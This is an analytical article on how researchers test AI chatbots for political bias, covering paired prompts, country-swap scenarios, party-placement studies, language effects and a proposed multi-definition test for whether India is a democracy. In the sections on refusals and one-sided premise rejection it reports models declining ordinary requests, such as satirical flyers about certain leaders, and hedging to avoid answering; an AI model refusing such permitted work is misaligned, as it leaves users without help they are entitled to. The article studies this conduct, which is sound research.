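Gun control and Second Amendment rights are a worse match because one is a policy and the other is a constitutional right. Many supporters of gun control say they respect the Second Amendment and disagree only about what it allows. Arguing against Second Amendment rights is therefore more radical than arguing against gun control, and a model that hedges when asked to do so may look biased toward gun owners. "Stricter gun laws" and "looser gun laws" would be closer opposites.

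Graders may understand "socialism" and "capitalism" differently. For socialism, one may think of the Soviet Union and another of Denmark, which combines a large welfare state with private business. Most elected Democrats also support a market economy, so the pair sets a minority position on the American left against one that both parties broadly accept.

Some of the other pairs are stranger. The dataset matches systemic racism, as the left-coded topic, with rugged individualism. But people on the left talk about systemic racism to condemn it, so a model's refusal to explain why systemic racism is good is not unfair to them. Another pair matches Hasan Piker, a socialist streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist whom many conservatives disown, and whether the two are equivalent is itself a political question.

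These mismatches don't all favor the same side, and they may partly cancel out in an average. But a tester who consistently chose more extreme counterparts for one side could make a fair model look biased.

### Two consistency scores

The researchers score each model in two ways. For *sentiment consistency*, a grader reads both answers in a pair and looks for differences in rhetoric, using a list of 38 techniques such as loaded words, selective caveats and burying a point in the middle of a paragraph. The grader then marks the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For *helpfulness consistency*, the grader reads each answer separately and marks it unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful.

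Each score is meant to detect a failure that the other misses. A model can sound the same about both sides by hedging everything, which isn't helpful. It can also be helpful by eagerly adopting whatever view the user requests, but then its rhetoric will differ between the two answers.

The helpfulness score is an average over all the answers, so it doesn't measure consistency, despite its name. If the three marks count as 0, 0.5 and 1, a model that always helps the left and always refuses the right gets 50%, the same as a model that always gives both sides partial help. Only the sentiment score could show the difference between these models.

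With GPT-5.5 as the grader, the main results were:

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The last row shows the effect of training a small model on about 1,000 prompts, with rewards for balanced framing and helpfulness. The trained model also came first on the average of the two scores when three other language models did the grading, and its result on Anthropic's paired prompts rose from 82% to 98%. This is good evidence that training can make a model's answers more alike, but weaker evidence of fairness, because the training rewards came from the same list of techniques as the test.

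Helpfulness scores depended heavily on how the request was worded. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 90% when asked to argue a point, but 39% when asked to "tell me" how good or bad something is. A request such as "tell me how bad Islam is" assumes the verdict, and a model loses points for questioning that assumption, whereas a request to argue is clearly an exercise. Adding Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness raised Claude's sentiment score to 50.8% and lowered its helpfulness score to 52.4%, so the average barely changed.

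### When equal treatment is wrong

Suppose one user asks a model to argue that Denmark is a democracy, and another asks it to argue that Denmark is not. In the second essay, the model could point out that the head of state inherits the position and that residents without citizenship can't vote in national elections. But an honest version of that essay will be much less convincing than the first, because nearly all the evidence is on the other side. To make them equally persuasive, the model would have to invent facts for the second essay or weaken the first.

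On India, an advocate for either side can use true and important facts. One essay can describe the voters who took away the BJP's majority, and the other can describe pressure on editors and opposition politicians. Two honest essays could be about equally strong, so a large difference in strength would be a sign of slant.

The two pairs have the same form, but a tester should expect equal persuasiveness only for India. For both countries, the model should accept both requests, put equal effort into them and hold them to the same standard of accuracy. An honest model would probably fail the Denmark pair on Anthropic's test, as it would the pair about the 2020 election. A tester could include the Denmark pair as a check, since a model that makes both cases equally convincing is probably misrepresenting the facts.

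### False balance and closed questions

Journalists use the term "false balance" for presenting a strong case and a weak one as equals. The usual example is a television debate between a climate scientist and someone who denies that the planet is warming.

Recent tests are designed to penalize false balance, which is one of the 38 techniques that count against a model's sentiment consistency. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a neutrality standard, written by senior experts, under which a model fails if it treats weak evidence as equal to strong evidence or refuses to argue a requested side. The model should also correct a loaded premise "without overcorrecting". *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which uses language models to judge encyclopedia articles, defines neutrality as covering significant views in proportion and not exaggerating fringe ones.

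All of these rules require evaluators to decide which views are fringe and which questions are closed, and evaluators can get this wrong. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that said COVID-19 was man-made. It dropped the rule that May, after scientists and the US government had started to take a laboratory origin more seriously. Someone writing a chatbot test in March 2021 could have penalized a model for presenting the idea as even a possibility.

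Evaluators may also make this decision without noticing. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* removed its definition of neutrality from the prompt and repeated a sample of the judgments. 86% stayed exactly the same, and only about 4% flipped between positive and negative. The graders were reliable, but they evidently applied a standard of neutrality that the prompt didn't supply, presumably including a standard for what counts as fringe.

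Results on climate change can be hard to interpret. Amayuelas and colleagues had 11 models write passages for and against positions on 14 topics. On climate, gender and immigration, 60% to 75% of the pairs were even-handed, compared with more than 82% on every other topic. In unbalanced pairs, the better passage usually argued in favor, which for climate meant supporting environmental policies. Readers could interpret this as bias or as a sign that the evidence favors that side. The evidence that human emissions warm the planet is very strong, but a dispute about environmental policy also involves costs and priorities, and the score combines all of these.

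It would therefore be better to treat particular claims, rather than whole topics, as settled. This would not resolve disputes over the word "democracy", since a BJP supporter may think India's status as a democracy is as settled as Denmark's.

### Swapping the countries in one story

Testers don't need to find opposites if they keep the facts fixed and change only the names. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) contains 61 scenarios about violations of international law. In one, Russia's armed forces bomb an apartment building to kill one suspected militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. In the paired version, Ukraine drops the bomb and the dead are Russian. The date, place name and numbers stay the same.

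Seven open-weight models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the attacker or defend the target. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the two answers in each of 5,600 pairs. It scored inconsistency from 0 to 3 in each of five areas (framing, severity, argument, legal standards and blame), for a total between 0 (identical treatment) and 15.

A raw score from this test means little, because a model's two long answers will differ somewhat even when the countries stay the same. Abboud and colleagues measured this variation by rewording only the opening line of the prompt. The average score was still 2.54, compared with 3.78 when they swapped the countries in the same scenarios, so about two thirds of the apparent bias was ordinary inconsistency.

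They therefore added control pairs, for which political bias should be small or absent. Some were real countries without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and others were invented, such as Valdoria and Kestran. The useful figure is the difference between a model's score on countries in conflict or tension and its score on the controls:

| Model | Conflict or tension | Controls | Difference | Premise rejected for one country only |
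|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 14.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | 2.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 0.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 1.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 0.7% |

GPT-OSS-20B would look more biased than Qwen3.5-397B without the controls, but it is inconsistent about everything, so with the controls it looks less than half as biased. GPT-OSS-120B has a low score partly because it often refused both versions of a scenario, which counts as equal treatment.

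The last column shows how often a model accepted a scenario with one country as the attacker but disputed it when the roles were reversed. Abboud and colleagues suggest that concern for accuracy partly explains this. A model may accept a story in which China attacks Taiwan but object that the reverse never happened or makes no sense. When they told the models to assume that all the stated facts were true, the score of Qwen3.5-122B fell by about one point, which is evidence that part of the difference comes from judging plausibility rather than from preferring one country. Users still get unequal help, but the remedy would be to train the model to accept hypothetical stories.

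Some models also objected that one of the parties is not a state. To see whether this explained the result, the researchers left out Israel and Palestine, China and Taiwan, and Serbia and Kosovo, which together had produced 27% of the one-sided rejections. The differences then ranged from 0.51 to 1.85 and stayed clearly above zero for all seven models, so disputes about statehood can't be the main cause.

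Abboud and colleagues also recorded which country came off better in each pair. India came off better in 124 of its 258 pairs with Pakistan and worse in 49, with no clear direction in the rest. Ukraine came off better than Russia in 176 pairs and worse in 28. But the invented country of Aurelia also came off better than Ferrum in about three quarters of the pairs that had a direction, perhaps because its name sounds nicer. A modest lean toward a real country is therefore weak evidence of political bias.

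### Refusals to criticize autocrats

For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Euronews reported the results in July 2026 as *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones*, a finding that sounds like plain political bias.

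The models refused 34% of these requests for Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which actively punish criticism of the authorities. They refused 14% for Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports, for example, that Claude wrote a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but declined to write one against Thailand's king or China's leader.

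"Western" is a loose description of a group that includes Japan and Taiwan. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments that allow criticism, so it would be wrong to conclude that they prefer autocrats. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, but they often cited the danger to protesters and rarely praised the rulers.

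The gap in refusals is large and probably real, but the Board says it can't determine the cause. The models may have learned from censored text, or their developers may have trained them to respect local laws. Some refusals may also have been meant to protect the user, since the request for a flyer mentioned a protest in the country. All the requests came from an address in Australia, but the prompts didn't include the user's location.

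Some further tests would help to show whether this is political bias:

- The Board asked only for criticism. If a model refuses a flyer against Thailand's king but writes one praising him, it favors royalists over reformers. If it refuses both, it is avoiding the subject.
- A tester could say that the user lives in Sydney and wants the limerick for a private joke. Refusals that continue would be hard to explain as concern for the user's safety.
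- Invented kingdoms, some with laws against insulting the monarch and some without, could serve as controls. They would show whether the models react to the law or to the particular country.
- Comparing left-wing and right-wing autocrats under similar laws would show whether the refusals follow ideology.

The Board's sample also leaves out the hard cases. Freedom House rates all five restrictive places "not free" and all five permissive ones "free", so India, which it rates "partly free", would not have fitted either group.

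### A midpoint in eight-party Sweden

Treating opposite sides alike is different from being in the political middle. In the study that introduced the Polarized Contrastive Pairs, models also chose between US policies and were placed on a scale with simulated politicians. The simulated Joe Biden was at −9.4 and the simulated Donald Trump at 9.7. Grok 4.3, at 3.0, was closer to the middle than Claude Opus 4.7 at −5.0 or GPT-5.5 at −8.0. But it scored 53% on Anthropic's paired prompts, while the other two each scored 90%.

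The middle is harder to locate in a country with many parties. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues took 107 policy proposals from Swedish voter guides, such as introducing an aviation tax (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, each in neutral, positive and negative wordings. Six models produced 148,302 texts, and the researchers compared the models' positions with those of the eight parties in parliament.

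All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences in distance was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The agreement among the models is suggestive, but they are too similar to count as six independent results. ChatGPT produced neutral or ambivalent text more often than the others, and Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender.

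Chalmers University of Technology's October 2026 press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*, describes the models as usually in the middle of Swedish politics. Whether they are depends on how the middle is defined. The Social Democrats lead the left bloc and are third from the left among the eight parties. In the 2022 election, parties to their left won about 12% of the vote and parties to their right about 56%. By party order or vote share, a model that agreed with the Social Democrats would be somewhat left of center. But they are Sweden's largest party and have governed for much of the past century, so many Swedes would consider their positions ordinary.

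### Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands

In Denmark, researchers led by Stephanie Brandl gave a candidate questionnaire to models behind several leading chatbots in February and March 2026. *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen article about the study, reports that the models' answers placed them at or to the left of the center, near the Social Democrats and a green party called The Alternative.

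Brandl's team then asked chatbots to recommend parties to fictitious voters, whose views came from real candidates' answers. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the centrist Moderates, and Liberal Alliance on the economic right. Some models never gave three other right-of-center parties, the Conservatives, Venstre and the Denmark Democrats, as a first choice. An average on a left–right scale could look balanced because errors toward the far left and the economic right would partly cancel, but supporters of the last three parties would still get poor advice.

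Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, asked whether models describe every party's positions equally well. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash short passages on where parties stood in the 2025 German and Dutch elections and had them explain those positions. With clear passages, the German parties all scored between 94% and 99%. The gaps grew when the passages were missing, vague or contradictory. When the relevant passage was missing, Qwen's score for the left-wing party Die Linke was 28 percentage points below its score for the other parties, because it often answered from memory.

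The models also softened some parties' language, most strongly for the right-wing Alternative for Germany (AfD) and least for the Social Democrats (SPD). Hiding the party names reduced the softening, especially for the AfD, and having the models answer in English narrowed the gaps between parties. Peters and colleagues suggest that the models tend toward a neutral style that the SPD's writing already resembles. A summary in that style would make the AfD sound milder than it is, which could help the party with moderate voters or annoy its supporters.

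This explanation is tentative. In the Netherlands the softening appeared only when the models answered in English, and it was about half as strong. The language models that graded the answers also disagreed more about softening than about other aspects of impartiality, and no humans checked their grades.

### One answer in two countries

The Swedish and Danish results use local parties as the reference, and the same answer can have a very different political position when compared with another country's parties. Suppose a chatbot recommends that the government guarantee health care for everyone and pay for it mainly through taxes. This is close to a consensus in Sweden, where the parties mostly argue about waiting times and private providers, but in the United States it would place the chatbot with the left of the Democratic Party.

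Conversely, an answer in favor of the death penalty for only the worst murders is fairly moderate in the United States, where many states still have it. The same answer would be far outside the mainstream in Germany, where the constitution abolished capital punishment.

A company that trains a model toward the American center will make it partisan on some issues in other countries. Using the local center would solve this, but the model would then give different advice to a Swede and an American who ask the same question. The standard would also depend on who is in power. If a government silences its opponents, the middle of the remaining parties moves toward the government.

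*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from groups with opposing views while keeping their approval balanced. In a study with 7,434 participants, the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal by this standard, and Grok's did not. Because the definition does not need a left–right scale, it could work with Sweden's eight parties as easily as with America's two, though an answer that earns balanced approval from Swedish groups may not do so from American ones.

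### The language of the question

What a single model treats as neutral can shift with the language of the prompt. Amayuelas and colleagues tested this in 16 languages, including Hindi. For each model, language and topic, they requested ten passages in favor, ten against and ten neutral. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the passages in favor from those against, and used it to see where the neutral passages fell between the two. They call the average position of the neutral passages the neutral point.

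Differences connected with language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, topic for 26%, and the choice of model for 12%. The pattern was similar across models, so switching from one company's chatbot to another's would not remove it.

These percentages describe only a small part of the total variation. About 88% of the total came from differences between the ten prompts, such as requests for a news article or a report, that each model received on the same topic in the same language. A single answer in any language is therefore a poor guide to a model's usual position.

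The languages also had almost no fixed lean across topics. A language could be closer to the "for" side on one topic and closer to the "against" side on another, so a tester can't correct the scores by subtracting a constant for Hindi or Spanish. Language explained the most variation for democracy (11.4%) and the least for renewable energy (2.8%).

Translation may explain part of this. The researchers used one set of translated phrases, and the Thai words for "supporting" and "opposing" may be stronger or weaker than the English ones. As a rough check, they swapped near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" within a language. This moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. Translation could therefore explain the whole result only if its effect were considerably larger than that of swapping a synonym.

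The neutral point also depends on the model's own arguments. If a model wrote a milder case against democracy in Thai than in English, its neutral point would shift even if the neutral passages were the same. Amayuelas and colleagues make no claim about which language is more left-wing or more accurate. Some variation between languages may be legitimate, since a Hindi text about democracy may reasonably use Indian examples and a Portuguese text may use Brazilian ones.

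This is a practical problem for the question about India. English and Hindi are both widely used in Indian politics, and language mattered most on the topic of democracy. A test that uses only English prompts is weak evidence of how the same chatbot answers a voter who asks in Hindi.

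## How can a test avoid settling the dispute in advance?

A test settles the dispute about India in advance if its scoring rule uses only one definition of democracy. A tester can avoid this by scoring each answer under several definitions and publishing how much the result depends on them. Researchers have tried most parts of such a test separately, often on other subjects. Combining them to test chatbots on a question like the one about India is still a proposal.

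### Definitions that each side accepts

The tester should collect definitions of democracy from people who disagree about India as well as from political scientists. At least three would probably come up: *contested elections*; *elections plus freedoms*, as in V-Dem's electoral index; and *majority rule*, under which the government does what most voters want and voters can replace it.

BJP supporters and critics would then each say whether they would use the definitions attributed to their side. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed a similar check for chatbot answers, in which people on each side say whether an answer fairly includes their view. Applying the check to definitions is new, but it should catch caricatures. For example, a critic writing the supporters' majority-rule definition might leave out voters' power to replace the government,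 making it sound like a defense of unlimited rule.

This step responds to a real grievance. *Assembly Elections 2026*, an article in the Indian magazine *Open*, calls V-Dem's "electoral autocracy" label one-sided and blames liberal political scientists in the West for making it fashionable to describe India as a non-democracy.

Written definitions can also change the scores. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had language models place Middle Eastern parties and politicians on 21-point scales, first without definitions and then with them. The definitions moved scores by 1.8 points on average and reduced the average gap between two raters from 2.81 points to 2.50. This is good evidence that definitions affect scores but weaker evidence that they make scores more accurate, because two models that follow the same arbitrary instruction will also agree more. For that reason,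 Gara isn't quite right to argue that an arbitrary push would not have brought independent raters closer together.

Some disagreements remain no matter how the terms are defined. When a party had toppled one political order and now defended another, the models agreed on the facts but differed on which order counted as "the regime". Gara concludes that choosing between them is a political judgment. The word "still" in the India question is similarly ambiguous, since the comparison may be with India in 2010 or during the emergency of the 1970s. A tester can ask about both periods but can't show that either is the proper comparison.

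### Answers that name their definition

An answer would pass if it says which definition it uses and is accurate under that definition. Researchers who study ambiguous questions already ask models for answers in this form. *CondAmbigQA* (2025) has models list each interpretation of a question with its preconditions, followed by an answer that cites evidence. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) has models give up to five interpretations, each with its own answer. One of its examples is "What other state ruled it?", where the answer depends on which state "other" refers to.

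Fixing the interpretation usually settles a question like that. With India, people can agree on a definition and still dispute the answer, so the grader has to check the evidence as well as the verdict:

| Definition | What an accurate answer could say about India |
|---|---|
| Contested elections | Yes. Voters removed a national government in 2014 and took away the BJP's majority in 2024. |
| Elections plus freedoms | No, according to V-Dem, though India's government and others dispute such ratings. |
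| Majority rule | Voters chose the government, but people disagree about how far pressure on the press and opposition limits their choice. |

For the middle row, the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reports that V-Dem gave India 0.38 on its electoral index for 2025, well below the 0.5 needed to count as a democracy. The dates a chatbot gives also matter. If it says that India became an autocracy in 2017, it matches V-Dem's label but overstates V-Dem's certainty. According to The Wire, V-Dem described India's classification as uncertain from 2015 to 2018 and as certain only from 2019.

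An answer can pass without covering every definition, because some users want a short reply. But a model that always used the critics' definition could be accurate every time and still be slanted. So the tester should also record which definition each model uses, or puts first, over many runs.

### Countries on which coders agree

The test should include countries where a plain answer is warranted, such as Denmark and North Korea. Otherwise a model could do well by treating every case as a matter of opinion.

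Testers can find these countries by checking how much V-Dem's experts disagree. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* reports that the average standard deviation of the experts' ratings was about 0.25 for Denmark and Switzerland and 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya. But countries with little disagreement tend to be rich democracies, so choosing only by this measure would mostly yield countries where "yes" is correct. The test also needs clear autocracies, even if experts disagree about some details of how they work.

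Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) included questions of this kind in a test of older models in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They wanted direct answers to 44 questions about voting and 48 based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. On the rights questions, GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time.

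These percentages are rough, because GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and a small human check found 75% agreement. The choice of questions is also debatable, since the declaration includes a right to paid holidays, which many people would not consider settled. For regimes, a tester could require supporters and critics of the BJP to agree on a country's label before using that country as a clear case.

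### Raters from several sides

Accuracy checks don't show whether people on each side consider an answer fair. Stray's study of balanced approval tested this on 20 disputed American issues. Participants first gave their own position on an issue by answering a standard survey question. They then read one answer to a question based on a real Reddit post and said how far they approved of it. The study converted their replies to a scale from 0 to 1, with these averages:

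| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative view only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal view only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

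Stray defines the most neutral answer as the one with "maximum equal approval". An answer drops out if another gets more approval from one side without losing any from the other. The most neutral of the remaining answers is the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. Grok's default answers had almost no gap, but both sides preferred the answers with a paragraph for each view, so the default answers drop out. A refusal that everyone disliked equally would fail for the same reason.

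The two-paragraph answer was the most neutral on 60% of issues, and on average each side approved of it at most 10% less than an answer that took its own side. The gap was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion. Some people object to hearing the other side at all, and one participant complained that school vouchers don't have two sides.

The study is much better suited to comparing types of answer than to judging a single answer. It collected 29,736 sets of ratings for 1,600 answers, or about 19 people per answer. If the two sides were equally large and ratings within each had a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap between their average ratings of one answer would have a margin of error of about 0.27. That is more than twice the average gap for GPT's default answers, which was 0.12.

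A test of the India question could recruit supporters and critics of the BJP in the same way and have everyone score the same vignettes. The shared vignettes would help separate strict raters from those who see India differently. Sachdeva and Boudol set a partial precedent by using shared comments to place language models on the same scale as people. Using shared vignettes with political opponents who judge chatbots is still a proposal.

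### Uncertainty with every score

V-Dem publishes a range with each country's score, and a tester should do the same for each chatbot. The range has to cover differences caused by prompt wording as well as random differences between runs. Prompt wording caused most of the variation that Amayuelas and colleagues found, even when they turned off random sampling. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) varied the language, instructions, option order and assigned persona in a Political Compass test. Each of these changes significantly affected the results on both axes for all seven models with more than a billion parameters.

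If a tester asks "Is India still a democracy?" a hundred times in the same words, the range will be narrow but will apply only to that wording. A better test would divide the same hundred runs among many phrasings, in Hindi as well as English.

### Scoring confidence in a disputed label

Suppose a tester asks 100 experts whether India is a democracy or an autocracy, and 60 choose "democracy". The tester then asks a model for the probability that a randomly chosen expert said "democracy". The model can answer without deciding which label is right. This test would need a new survey, because V-Dem's experts answer narrower questions.

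If the model gives a probability of *q*, its squared error is (1 − *q*)² when the expert chose "democracy" and *q*² when the expert chose "autocracy". Its expected squared error, where lower is better, is:

0.6 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.4 × *q*²

A model that gives 0.6 has an expected error of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. A model that gives 0.95 has 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025, or about 0.36. The table compares these with a country that every expert calls a democracy:

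| Probability given to "democracy" | Error for India (60% of experts) | Error for Denmark (100% of experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.003 |

If *p* is the share of experts who choose "democracy", the expected error equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term comes from disagreement among the experts, and no model can reduce it. The second term is the model's error, which is zero when *q* equals *p*.

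Many tests instead treat the majority's label as the correct answer. Under that rule, the model that gave 0.95 for India would have an error of 0.0025, and the one that gave 0.6 would have an error of 0.16. The tester would reward the model that ignored the dispute. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) criticizes this practice and proposes measures that use the whole spread of human judgments. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues similarly for training models on the spread of labels, and *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) uses a squared-error score of this type for images that people label differently.

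GPT-6 Luna, which was overconfident about V-Dem's ratings, is often nearly certain on other political questions too. When Denney and DiGiuseppe had models judge which of two European parties was further right, 74% of GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16% for Qwen3.8-27B. Some companies don't provide such probabilities. A tester can instead ask the model to state a probability, or ask it for a label many times and count the replies, but the two methods may give different results.

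The score also reflects any bias that the experts share. Suppose 60% of them choose "democracy", but only 40% would have done so without a common lean toward India's government. A model that gave 0.4 would have an expected error of 0.28, while one that reproduced the lean by giving 0.6 would have an expected error of 0.24. The biased model would therefore score better, and surveying more experts with the same lean would not fix this.

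Asking about each side separately would show whether a model can predict how the sides differ, which an average hides. If 90% of BJP supporters and 30% of critics call India a democracy, the average for an equal mix of the two is 60%. A model that predicts 90% for supporters and 30% for critics captures the dispute better than one that predicts only the average.

### Multiverse analysis

A ranking of chatbots still depends on choices about definitions, topic weights and graders. Multiverse analysis repeats a calculation under every defensible combination of such choices. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as listing the decisions, finding reasonable alternatives for each, discarding combinations that don't make sense, and running the analysis for all the rest.

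Linde and colleagues applied it to a study of friendships in Chicago elementary schools, which had reported that helpful children were more likely to have friends and that children tended to befriend classmates who were about as helpful as they were. They tried 324 combinations of choices. The first finding held in 319 of them, and the second in only 47. Readers of the original study could not have known that the first finding depended so much less on these choices.

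Rankings of language models can be just as fragile. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026), 7 of 15 pairs of models switched order depending on the language of the evaluation. GPT-4o was about 36 points ahead of GPT-5.4 in English and about 11 points behind in Spanish. Scores can also depend on the grader. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, four language models rated articles for neutrality. Their marks were usually within a point of each other, but all four gave the same mark to just 34% of the Wikipedia articles and 14% of the Grokipedia articles.

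Some results do hold across graders. For example, the three graders that Amayuelas and colleagues used agreed on the ranking of the worst topics. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026), which covers models that convert text into numbers, sensibly gives its strongest recommendation only if a model's rank is stable across different datasets and ranking methods.

### An invented example

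Suppose testers ask Models A and B about disputed countries, such as India, and agreed ones, such as Denmark. Two graders record the percentage of answers that apply a given definition correctly. The testers consider two ways to weight the countries: equally, or with disputed countries counting three times as much. Three definitions, two graders and two weightings make 12 combinations. All the numbers here are invented:

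| Definition | Grader | A: disputed / agreed | B: disputed / agreed | A's lead, equal weights | A's lead, 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested elections | 1 | 70 / 90 | 60 / 92 | +4 | +7 |
| Contested elections | 2 | 80 / 96 | 72 / 96 | +4 | +6 |
| Majority rule | 1 | 64 / 88 | 56 / 92 | +2 | +5 |
| Majority rule | 2 | 76 / 92 | 72 / 92 | +2 | +3 |
| Elections plus freedoms | 1 | 62 / 90 | 70 / 90 | −4 | −6 |
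| Elections plus freedoms | 2 | 76 / 96 | 72 / 96 | +2 | +3 |

In the top row, A averages 80 and B averages 76 with equal weights, so A leads by 4. If disputed countries count three times as much, the averages fall to 75 and 68, and A leads by 7.

A leads in 10 of the 12 combinations and by 2.3 points on average, but B leads when Grader 1 applies the definition that includes freedoms. The tester can report that A did better under the contested elections and majority rule definitions, whichever grader and weighting they used. Under elections plus freedoms, the graders disagree about which model is ahead, so the tester should report no ranking for that definition and no overall winner.

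The leads must also be larger than random error. If two models score 80% and 82%, a tester would need about 3,000 independent answers from each to get the margin of error on the difference down to two points.

The result of ten out of 12 depends on what the tester chose to include, so it is not the probability that A is better. Adding more versions of "elections plus freedoms" could give B many more wins. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) shows how politics can affect such choices. AI agents assigned opposing viewpoints analyzed the same survey data on immigration and welfare. Across 4,392 analyses without major errors, their choices of method differed systematically by viewpoint. The tester should therefore let each side propose additions and fix the list before seeing any results.

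If an ordering must hold under every combination, one silly definition could block every ranking. Someone therefore has to judge which options are defensible, and the best safeguard is probably to publish the reason for each and let readers remove those they reject.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no design can make an AI system fully neutral. The political center is itself a position, and silence tends to favor whoever is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality promotes particular values, such as tolerance. There are also technical obstacles, since people choose the training data, and a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a single answer.

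They nevertheless think that neutrality comes in degrees and is worth approximating. They describe eight ways to do it, which would work roughly like this on the India question:

| Level | Approximation | What it would mean for India | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| One answer | Avoidance | It describes Indian elections but gives no verdict | The choice of facts can still suggest one |
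| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Someone decides what is reasonable, and weak views may look strong |
| One answer | Output transparency | It takes a view and labels it as one-sided | The answer can still influence people |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | It treats BJP supporters and critics alike | It can't adapt to what each user needs |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own view | It may reinforce their biases |
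| One system | System transparency | Its developer publishes its known leans | Publishing a lean doesn't remove it |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | People choose among chatbots with different leans | They may not know the leans, and some chatbots may mislead them |

The argument is convincing against any test that treats the political center as neutral. It is weaker against a test of even-handedness, which compares how a model treats different positions and doesn't need a neutral point between them. Such a test still relies on values, including accuracy and a fair hearing for each side. Fisher and colleagues accept that some limited forms of neutrality may be possible for people who share values like these. Somebody who thinks defenders of India's government deserve no hearing would reject the test regardless of how its statistics were changed.

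The design combines several of these approximations. It checks for reasonable pluralism by looking for named definitions, and for uniform neutrality by comparing answers to opposing users. Publishing a separate result for each definition would be a form of system transparency, like the "political nutrition label" Fisher and colleagues propose for listing a model's leans.

### Hedging, cost and the choice of sides

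Including agreed countries in the test prevents a model from scoring well by always hedging. A model that always gives a probability of 0.5 has an error of 0.25 for India, a disputed country, which is barely worse than the best possible 0.24. But it also has an error of 0.25 for Denmark, an agreed country, where a confident model's error is almost zero. Written answers must name a definition and apply it, so a model can't score well on those by saying only that "views differ".

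The objection about cost is only partly right, because machine grading has become very cheap. At the batch prices that Denney and DiGiuseppe report, having GPT-6 Luna answer all 9,063 of their questions about countries would cost about 11 cents. Grading long answers would cost more, but probably still much less than recruiting people. Many of the combinations in a multiverse analysis also cost nothing extra. The 12 in the invented example need only six sets of grades, because changing the weights only means recalculating scores from the same grades.

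The main expense is people, especially if a tester needs enough supporters and critics in several countries and languages. Linde and colleagues suggest a "mini-multiverse" of the most important choices when a full multiverse is impractical. They say researchers should register those choices in advance, because deciding which ones are important gives them another chance to influence the result.

The design still requires someone to choose which sides count. Stray reduces the problem by defining sides separately for each issue. This matters in practice because Americans' views on labor unions and the death penalty did not fit the usual liberal–conservative divide well. Future studies could also use survey data to find a small set of positions that represents a population proportionally.

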